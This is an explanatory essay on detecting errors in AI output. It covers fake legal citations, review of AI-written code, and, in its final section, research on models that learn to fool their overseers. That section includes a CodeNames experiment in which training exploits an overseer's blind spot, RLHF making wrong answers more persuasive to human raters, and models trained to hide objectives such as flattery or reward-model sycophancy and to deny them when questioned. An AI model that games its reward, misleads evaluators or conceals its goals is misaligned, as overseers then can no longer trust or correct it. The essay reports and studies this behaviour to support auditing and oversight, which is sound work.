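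Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* had found 160 cases involving people representing themselves and 114 involving lawyers. The lawyers' share was about 40% in both counts.

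These counts don't show that lawyers check their citations better than other people, because we don't know how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. The two groups also face different opponents. When someone sues a company without a lawyer, lawyers with a database subscription will usually read their citations, but a lawyer who cites an invented case against an unrepresented tenant may never be challenged. About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This may reflect a lack of time and support, but small practices also make up much of the profession.

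The entries do show that lawyers often fail to catch invented cases despite their training. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers have told courts they lacked the time to check. Recognising well-known cases also helps less than it used to. In Liu and colleagues' tests of eight default ChatGPT models, the oldest model mostly cited landmark cases, while newer models cited more obscure cases, and more of them per document.

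Judges can miss invented cases too. In a Georgia divorce dispute described in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that apparently relied on fake cases, and the trial judge signed it. An appeals court later vacated the order.

### Who finds them, and who doesn't

Opposing lawyers have an obvious reason to look for fake citations, and they can also receive money for finding them. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyers found that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower's lawyer responded with more fake cases, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners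 to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found their fake citations.

But opposing lawyers miss fake citations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fake citations in two briefs. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the opposing lawyers learned of the problem only when the court raised it, and the court refused to award them fees. UIC Law Library also describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which the court itself found that roughly half of the cases cited in a brief did not exist or had other problems. Pfefferkorn attributes the discoveries in her sample to opposing lawyers, the court or both, but does not give separate totals, so we can't tell from these examples whether courts or opposing lawyers find more.

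Charlotin's database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. MPR News (2025) reports that in July 2025, when the database had 206 cases, Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more". AI-written filings are common. The Decoder describes a study in which a detector flagged 18% of sampled federal complaints from early 2026 as AI-generated, up from 3.5% in 2024. Most of these may contain no invented cases, but the database can't show how many do.

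This also makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, Robert reports. Liu and colleagues found a less steady improvement in the models that free ChatGPT users got by default. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25% in early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models and checking habits may both have improved since then. But a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). If misdescribed cases are replacing invented ones, the recorded total could fall simply because the errors are harder to find.

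Researchers could measure how often opposing parties catch invented cases by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. The catch rate would be the share of invented cases that the opponent had challenged.

### Training, access or incentive

Access to a case database and a reason to check seem to matter more than legal training in catching invented cases. The lawyers on both sides of *Mata* had similar training, but the airline's lawyers had an incentive to distrust the brief and, presumably, a better way of checking it. Self-represented people usually lack commercial databases and often don't know that AI systems invent cases, according to Liu and colleagues. The free lookup tool that Hicks describes, which draws on more than 18 million citations, makes up for much of the missing access, but people still need to know that AI systems invent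 cases.

Knowing how language models fail may therefore be more useful here than knowing the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. This is weak evidence, because students who check more are more likely to come across fabrications.

Looking up a case can also mislead someone who doesn't read the result. Judges quote fake cases when they reprimand the people who cited them, so a search for a fake case can return a genuine opinion. Text from one fake case entered the main commercial databases this way. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the publishers removed the searchable text and added disclaimers.

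Legal training matters much more when the cited case is real. Anyone can compare a quotation with the original, but a lay reader of *Byrd v. State* might well stop at the passage describing the camping law. It helps that an opponent has an incentive to pay a lawyer to spend hours reading the cited cases. But paying a lay reader to look harder would not teach them which courts' decisions bind which courts.

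Misapplied rules probably take the most specialised knowledge to catch, but court records provide little evidence about who catches them. A judge who rejects an argument because it cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction often has no reason to ask whether AI wrote it, since lawyers made that mistake long before chatbots existed.

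## Programmers checking AI-written code

Unlike a lawyer checking a brief, a programmer can run a piece of code to see what it does. However, this only shows how the code handles the inputs somebody thought to try. Finding other faults requires reading the code, and even a careful reader will miss some if they don't know the project it belongs to.

### Running, reading and knowing the project

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a function that should open files in one folder and no others. Suppose a clinic asks an AI system for such a function, so that its staff can open patient records, and gets this:

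```python
def open_record(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/records"):
        raise PermissionError("Not a patient record")
    return open(full_path)
```

The clinic's programmer runs three tests, and all three pass. The function opens /records/smith.txt. It raises an error for /payroll/smith.txt and for /records/../payroll/smith.txt, which uses two dots to try to get out of the records folder.

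But the third line checks only that the path begins with "/records". If the clinic keeps old files in a folder called /records_deleted, the function will open those too. A programmer who has seen this mistake before would probably spot it. She could then add a fourth test, which would catch the same mistake in any later version.

The function also breaks a project rule. The clinic must know who has looked at each patient's record, so its programmers always open records through a shared function that logs the user's name. The new function opens records without logging the name. An outside security expert could study these five lines closely and still miss this fault, because nothing in them refers to a log. A colleague who has worked on the clinic's software for a year might notice it in seconds. A receptionist who tried the program would see that it opens records and would have no reason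 to suspect either fault.

### What the tests let through

Developers of AI models often measure coding ability with tests alone. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a *patch*, or proposed change to the code, and succeeds if the patch passes tests that people have screened for fairness.

Other researchers later wrote stronger tests for the same problems. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that, of 14,446 AI-written patches that passed the original tests, 18.6% failed the stronger ones. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

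Shen and colleagues rechecked 90 patches against the problem description and the official fix. They overturned eight of the 60 failures, mostly because a test required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the wording of a message. They judged three of the 30 patches that had passed every test to be wrong, because they mishandled an input the tests didn't cover.

Even a patch that works may be unwelcome. In the work behind METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to use:

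| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests included with the patch | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but the other faults were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. Four patches are very few, and the readers did not run these projects.

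METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used maintainers, the programmers who decide which patches to merge into an open-source project's official code. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told which patches were AI-written.

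The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed, depending on the model, and only 68% of the human patches. METR treats the 68% as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides the AI models' acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the passing AI patches.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whether a person or an AI system wrote it, which may not be true. The human patches had also been through rounds of feedback before the projects merged them, whereas each model had one attempt. If the 47 human patches were sound, the 68% acceptance rate means that the maintainers had a false-alarm rate of about 32%. They also rated most of these patches at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so some of the rejections were probably over small matters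 of taste.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting AI patches. Some didn't fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of the Opus 4 patches they rejected worked and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models from the same period.

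The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A later benchmark from the AI company Cognition scores patches against criteria that more than 20 maintainers helped write. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met them on 13.4% of the hardest tasks, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). That figure covers only the hardest tasks, so it doesn't mean models have got worse since the METR study.

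### Experience and security flaws

Maintainers know their projects, but catching a flaw like the one in the third line of the clinic's function requires knowledge of attacks. One might expect programmers to gain that knowledge through years of practice.

In 2013, long before language models wrote much code, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the same small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, one of which lets an attacker send commands to the database through a web form. No developer found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of the difference between developers probably came from how readily they flagged code.

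The experiment had 30 people and seven flaws, so it could have missed a modest benefit of experience. But there are reasons to expect the benefit to be small. Many companies expect developers to check security without training them to do it, so someone can review code for ten years and learn little about attacks. Attention also matters, because many developers who overlook a common vulnerability can find it once somebody warns them it is there. So the clinic might gain more by asking its reviewer "can anyone use this to open a file outside the folder?" than by finding a more senior reviewer.

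### Judging code that an AI system wrote

Reading a whole program takes time, so some researchers have proposed that programmers review something shorter, such as *assertions*, which are lines of code that check a result and raise an error if it is wrong. An AI system could write assertions that describe what a function should do. A programmer could then review those and let the computer check the function against them.

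This works only if programmers can tell a good assertion from a bad one. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, describe a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model's assertion for it requires that, whenever the answer is yes, the list contains two unequal numbers that close together. The assertion sounds right but is wrong for the list 3 and 3. The two numbers are zero apart, so the function correctly answers yes, but the assertion raises an error because they are equal.

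The researchers asked 86 Python programmers to each judge ten assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for short functions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Catching 49% of the incorrect assertions while wrongly rejecting 26% of the correct ones gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6, similar to that of the lay people who questioned GPT-3.5 about surgery and contract law. The tasks are too different to rank the two groups, but the programmers were judging work in their own field.

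Plain-language comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Programmers who saw a misleading comment were less accurate than those who saw an exact one, and more confident than those who saw none. Ten other developers, thinking aloud as they worked, often compared the assertion with the function's documentation phrase by phrase. This method finds missing requirements fairly well, but it can miss a slight logical error in an assertion that repeats the documentation's wording.

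Experiments on how AI assistants affect code security have had mixed results. According to the summary in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Perry and colleagues found that developers with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks while rating it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences on a single task in the language C, and Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated method that is unsafe for protecting passwords. Warnings did not stop participants from relying too much on the chatbot.

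A label saying that an author used AI also doesn't seem to make reviewers stricter, at least where everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece carried a randomly assigned note saying whether its author had used AI and whether the author's rank was the most junior or a very senior one.

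The note about AI changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments, but engineers rated identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Senior engineers did this about as much as junior ones. Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. However, some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, and partway through the study the researchers had to require at least one comment.

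In everyday work, programmers also have far more code to review than they did two years ago. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracks public AI research and development projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the starting level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The fall could mean that reviewers are skimming, or that the code is better and needs fewer comments.

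*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines what happened after AI-labelled code changes at one company. After such a change, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week than after other changes. However, authors were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. This is mildly reassuring, but counting bug fixes misses bugs that nobody has noticed, and the flaw in the clinic's function could remain for years without prompting a fix.

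### Owners who cannot read their own code

Many people now build software by describing what they want to an AI system and accepting the code without reading it, which programmers call *vibe coding*. Their first check is to try the program.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compared non-developers, novices and professionals who code with AI. Some non-developers reported never checking the code before using it, but no novices or professionals did. About 45% of professionals said they always checked. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forums and reports by practitioners, describes how people often skip reading the code and instead run the program, treating success as proof that the code is correct, or ask the AI system to find its own mistakes. If something breaks, an owner who hasn't read the code can only go back to the AI system. *Professional Software Developers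 Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) relays the case of a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat.

An owner who tries the program thoroughly can find many faults. For *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers had three AI coding systems each build four small web applications, such as a shop and a photo gallery. Each application went through the same four stages: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation of the code and a change to an existing feature. After every stage, the researchers checked the application against expectations written in advance. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. An owner without such a list would have to remember to retest the old features whenever a new one was added.

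Security flaws are much harder for such an owner to catch, because the program works as intended for everyone except an attacker. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined scripts of the kind that a non-expert might request from three AI platforms, and reports vulnerabilities in every script. The review used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and AI reviewers often raise false alarms, so the true share may be lower. Even so, the owner probably could not have found the real vulnerabilities. The paper also cites an experiment in which beginning programming students correctly understood AI-written code only 32% of the time.

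A plain-language explanation of what code does might let people check it using knowledge of their own field instead of programming knowledge. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. The participants read an AI system's explanations of eight analyses of a television maker's sales, with the code hidden. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and promised a $6 bonus, on top of $8 in base pay, to the three who found the most flaws.

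Participants still missed many flaws that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI was supposed to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Noticing this takes no expertise, yet only five of the ten participants did. When the researchers broke the explanation into labelled steps for a new group, eight of nine people noticed the mistake. When the researchers also listed two alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. The alternatives were technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

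Omissions were especially hard to find. Most participants did not object that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although people in marketing plan around holidays every year. When the AI chose new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one it should have added. These participants were domain experts in marketing but lay raters in data analysis, and they seem to have left much of their marketing knowledge unused once the explanation turned to statistics.

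### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could help programmers find errors in the code they were grading. The model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained by RLHF to write critiques, or lists of comments on particular lines of code.

The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers surely exist, but OpenAI used the judgements of these ones.

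The study used both planted and natural bugs. Contractors planted bugs by adding subtle errors to ChatGPT's code, and were asked to make sure that an AI critic missed each error in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ones that an earlier rater had caught in ChatGPT's answers. They were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had chosen bugs that gave an AI critic trouble. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs planted in the same way, and without extra search it tended to leave out types of error that were rare among those bugs. On the natural bugs, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time.

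McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews. They rank missing knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. If they are right, the contractors were capable of finding many of the bugs they missed.

The critic's main weakness was inventing bugs. On a function much like the clinic's, it correctly warned that checking the start of a path is insecure. But it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which is hardly a vulnerability. Some contractors therefore started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted, edited or added to them:

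| | Serious bugs covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

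In one experiment, an early critic barely helped contractors decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem was correct, because it usually failed to find the bug. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide and could not run the code.

Developers who receive a list of faults may also stop looking for others. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers completed 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, some unaided and some starting from an automated review. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more minor problems, but did not reliably report more of the serious ones.

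### AI reviewers in 2026

Current models miss few planted bugs in short, self-contained code, but some raise many false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty computer hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that Chelate and Heuer found a similar pattern in statistical scripts, where the models almost always detected the planted flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

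Language models also do fairly well at finding known security flaws. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) collected code that GPT models had written for real developers and found 56 vulnerabilities in it using scanning software and manual inspection. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each detected 44 to 46 of them, or about 80%. These results can't be compared with Edmundson's experiment, in which nobody found all seven flaws, because the two sets of flaws are too different.

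Errors in larger projects are harder. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review their 90 patches, all for Django, a framework for building websites. The models could read the whole project, run it and write their own tests. By the corrected verdicts, 55 patches were wrong and 35 were right, and every one had passed the benchmark's tests. These are the catch rates with the models set to low and high effort:

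| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

Across all 810 reviews, including those at a medium setting, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, for a *d′* of about 1.15. The models named the real defect in most of their rejections, so few were lucky guesses.

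No people reviewed the same patches, so these results can't show whether a Django maintainer would have done better. Some of the misses may also be excusable, because the problem descriptions for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required what the failing tests checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI model to review every change, but the results don't make AI review look very good. Still, the Opus reviews cost about nine cents each, cheap enough for a team to run one on every patch even if they caught only half of what the tests missed.

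AI reviewers do worst when the fault depends on something that isn't written in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke the conventions of a particular field, and AI reviewers caught from 0% to 100% of them. They did well when the code still contained some hint of the convention. One function estimated an interest rate between two known rates with a method that the field doesn't use. In all five reviews, Claude raised a different concern and declared the function correct. A programmer who didn't know the convention would presumably have missed the bug too.

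*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where AI and human reviewers had both commented on the same AI-written file, the humans raised something the AI had missed. About a quarter of the humans' comments pointed out that something was missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers' comments. The AI reviewers' comments were more often about formatting. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project, and the best of the three reproduced 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

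This second test counts what people noticed and the AI missed, but not the reverse, and two good human reviewers might also have few concerns in common. These files are also instructions in ordinary language, not code. Still, a reviewer who says that a rule is out of date or a step is missing is usually drawing on the project's history, much of which exists only in people's memories. An AI reviewer could check the clinic's function against the logging rule if someone who knows the clinic first wrote the rule down where the AI could read it.

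## Persuasive wrong answers and hidden objectives

Training can shape a model's errors so that they get past reviewers, though nothing had shaped the flaw in the clinic's function this way. If raters reward answers that look right, a model can learn to make its wrong answers look right too, without anyone intending this or the model planning to deceive. A separate danger is that a model may pursue a goal it doesn't disclose, such as selling one manufacturer's painkillers.

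Persuasive wrong answers and hidden objectives call for different evidence. Someone with enough knowledge and time can catch a persuasive wrong answer by checking that answer alone. A hidden objective may leave every individual answer acceptable. Suppose that five brands of painkiller are equally good, and a chatbot recommends one of them 30% of the time instead of 20%. A pharmacist who reads ten recommendations would expect to see that brand about twice and will typically see it about three times, a difference that could easily be chance. In 1,000 recommendations she would expect about 200 and find about 300, far too many to be chance. Even then she would not know why the chatbot favours the brand.

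### How training finds a blind spot

An experiment based on the party game CodeNames shows how a model can learn to exploit an overseer's weakness. Each simplified game had six good words and four bad ones. A language model gave a one-word clue, and a second program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed. The overseer was a short program that estimated this score, and training rewarded the model for high estimates.

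A flawless overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are even closer. The researchers also wrote flawed overseers, including one that ignored some of the bad words.

Suppose the good words include *shark*, *whale*, *coral* and *harbour*, and the overseer ignores the bad word *submarine*. If the clue is "fish", the guesser picks *shark*, *whale* and *coral* before it reaches another bad word, so the true score and the estimate are both 3. If the clue is "ocean", the guesser picks *whale* and *coral*, then *submarine*, for a true score of 2. But the overseer ignores *submarine* and estimates 4, so training favours the worse clue. The model can learn to give such clues by trying many and repeating the kind that scores well, even without any information about which word the overseer ignores.

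With flawed overseers, the true score tended to level off during training while the overseer's estimate kept rising. The researchers then made the problem worse on purpose, by paying the model extra for fooling the overseer:

*R* = *R*ₒ + α(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ)

Here *R*ₒ is the flawed overseer's score, *R*ᵣ is a flawless overseer's score, and α is the strength of the extra incentive. With α at 0.375, "fish" would earn 3 and "ocean" would earn 4 + 0.375 × 2, or 4.75. At the same α, with an overseer that ignored one bad word in four, the true score fell by about 0.65 words. The overseer's estimate fell by only about 0.05, so a developer who saw only the estimates would have barely noticed the decline.

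AI assistance made up for some flaws but not others. When the model had to list the words it was aiming at, an overseer too lazy to go through all the good words could judge the list instead. When a second model pointed out dangerous bad words, a negligent overseer no longer had to find them. Neither kind of help worked for a biased overseer, which misjudged how similar two words were, because it still made the final judgement. The researchers wrote the programs in a way that guaranteed this pattern, so it illustrates an argument and is not evidence about people. But the argument seems sound. A critic could tell the daughter that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, which would help if she had never heard of the danger but not if she were convinced that anything sold without a prescription must be safe.

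### Training against real people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in human evaluators. People judged answers that small language models gave before and after RLHF on two tasks.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The stories came from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues had also used for sandwiching. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had access to the story but only three minutes to decide which answer was right.

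In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems. The ten evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about these stories, and once with a reward model that imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they first watched how the students worked. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly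 as high as the correlation between different students' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the students' verdicts (0.49).

After RLHF, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right:

| | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All verdicts that were mistaken, before | After |
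|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The figures for accepted answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. After the first story model was trained, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

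Training changed the errors, but the evaluators' effort did not fall. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Lay people find contradictions more easily than other errors, so training had removed the errors they were best able to catch.

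Faulty programs the model wrote before training typically failed the first test a student tried, but some of those it wrote after training passed all of the student's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so the students relied even more on their tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written after training passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set, while the one written before training passed 58.3%.

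Programming skill therefore did not keep the students from being misled. Nine in ten of them made more mistakes judging the model's programs after the model was trained. They accepted fewer wrong answers than the story readers, but they had more time, could run the programs and were doing a different task. Wen and colleagues did not vary skill within either task, so their results can't show whether a beginner would have done worse or a senior engineer better. An engineer who tested unusual inputs might well have caught more mistakes, because the model had been rewarded for passing only the simplest tests. But if a developer trained the model on that engineer's verdicts, the model could learn to exploit whatever the engineer tends not to test.

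### Does ordinary training do this?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that Wen and colleagues' training was realistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they point out that in the story task the model saw only the opening of each story during training. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

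Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full story for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. They conclude that the missing text entirely caused the original pattern. However, when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return. The missing text clearly stopped the model from learning the right answers, but something else must have contributed to the original result.

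The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also truncated, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect on programming. In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team replies that many companies without the largest budgets also truncate text. It also says it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

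The critique weakens the case that ordinary RLHF usually makes models misleading, but both the readers and the programmers still accepted many more wrong answers when they judged the finished models. The repeat experiment also suggests that the best protection may be to let whoever gives the reward see the evidence, since a model can then get more reward by being right.

### Length and references

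Raters may also reward features that have little to do with correctness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had five communication technology researchers, three as evaluators and two as analysts, assess answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The questions covered real events in the first round, everyday problems such as a delayed bus in the second, and things that did not exist in the third.

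The evaluators tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. When asked about an "AI & Democracy Summit" that had never taken place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible documents about related topics, not the event. In another case, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this list speculative and misleading. None of the evaluators reported the problem, although they knew the purpose of the study.

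This is a small qualitative study, and Oliveira and colleagues also found that the evaluators were inconsistent and sometimes marked down answers with good sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes people's preferences between answers to research questions more precisely. People preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations, and penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. But they also favoured longer answers, and length raised how often an answer won by an estimated 21 percentage points or so.

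So raters seem to notice a mismatch visible on the page, and they do not simply reward more references. But if a citation points to a real document that doesn't support the claim, as with misdescribed court cases, they would miss the problem unless they opened the document.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect their model's faulty programs with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe shown one right and one wrong program could tell them apart 99.3% of the time, but researchers had deliberately trained that model to write flawed programs. On the programs from Wen and colleagues' model, a similar probe did little better than guessing. A model that has only learned what raters like may have no internal sign of deception for a probe to detect.

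A goal that researchers have planted on purpose may be easier to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and asked other researchers to discover this goal. They first trained the model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. They then trained it not to reveal the goal when questioned.

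Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret.

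A home cook might notice chocolate in the model's risotto recipe but would have no reason to connect it with reward models. A researcher might suspect a training problem and could confirm it by finding the documents. The experiment can't separate the effects of expertise and access, because all the teams had expertise in AI and there was no team of lay people or domain experts with full access. Even the evidence about access is weak, because if access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access.

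### The same investigator with different tools

Automated audits can separate the effects of access and skill, because researchers can give the same AI investigator different tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

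The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any one of them was right:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, with a tool that alters the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
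| Chat, with a second model that writes many varied openings for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

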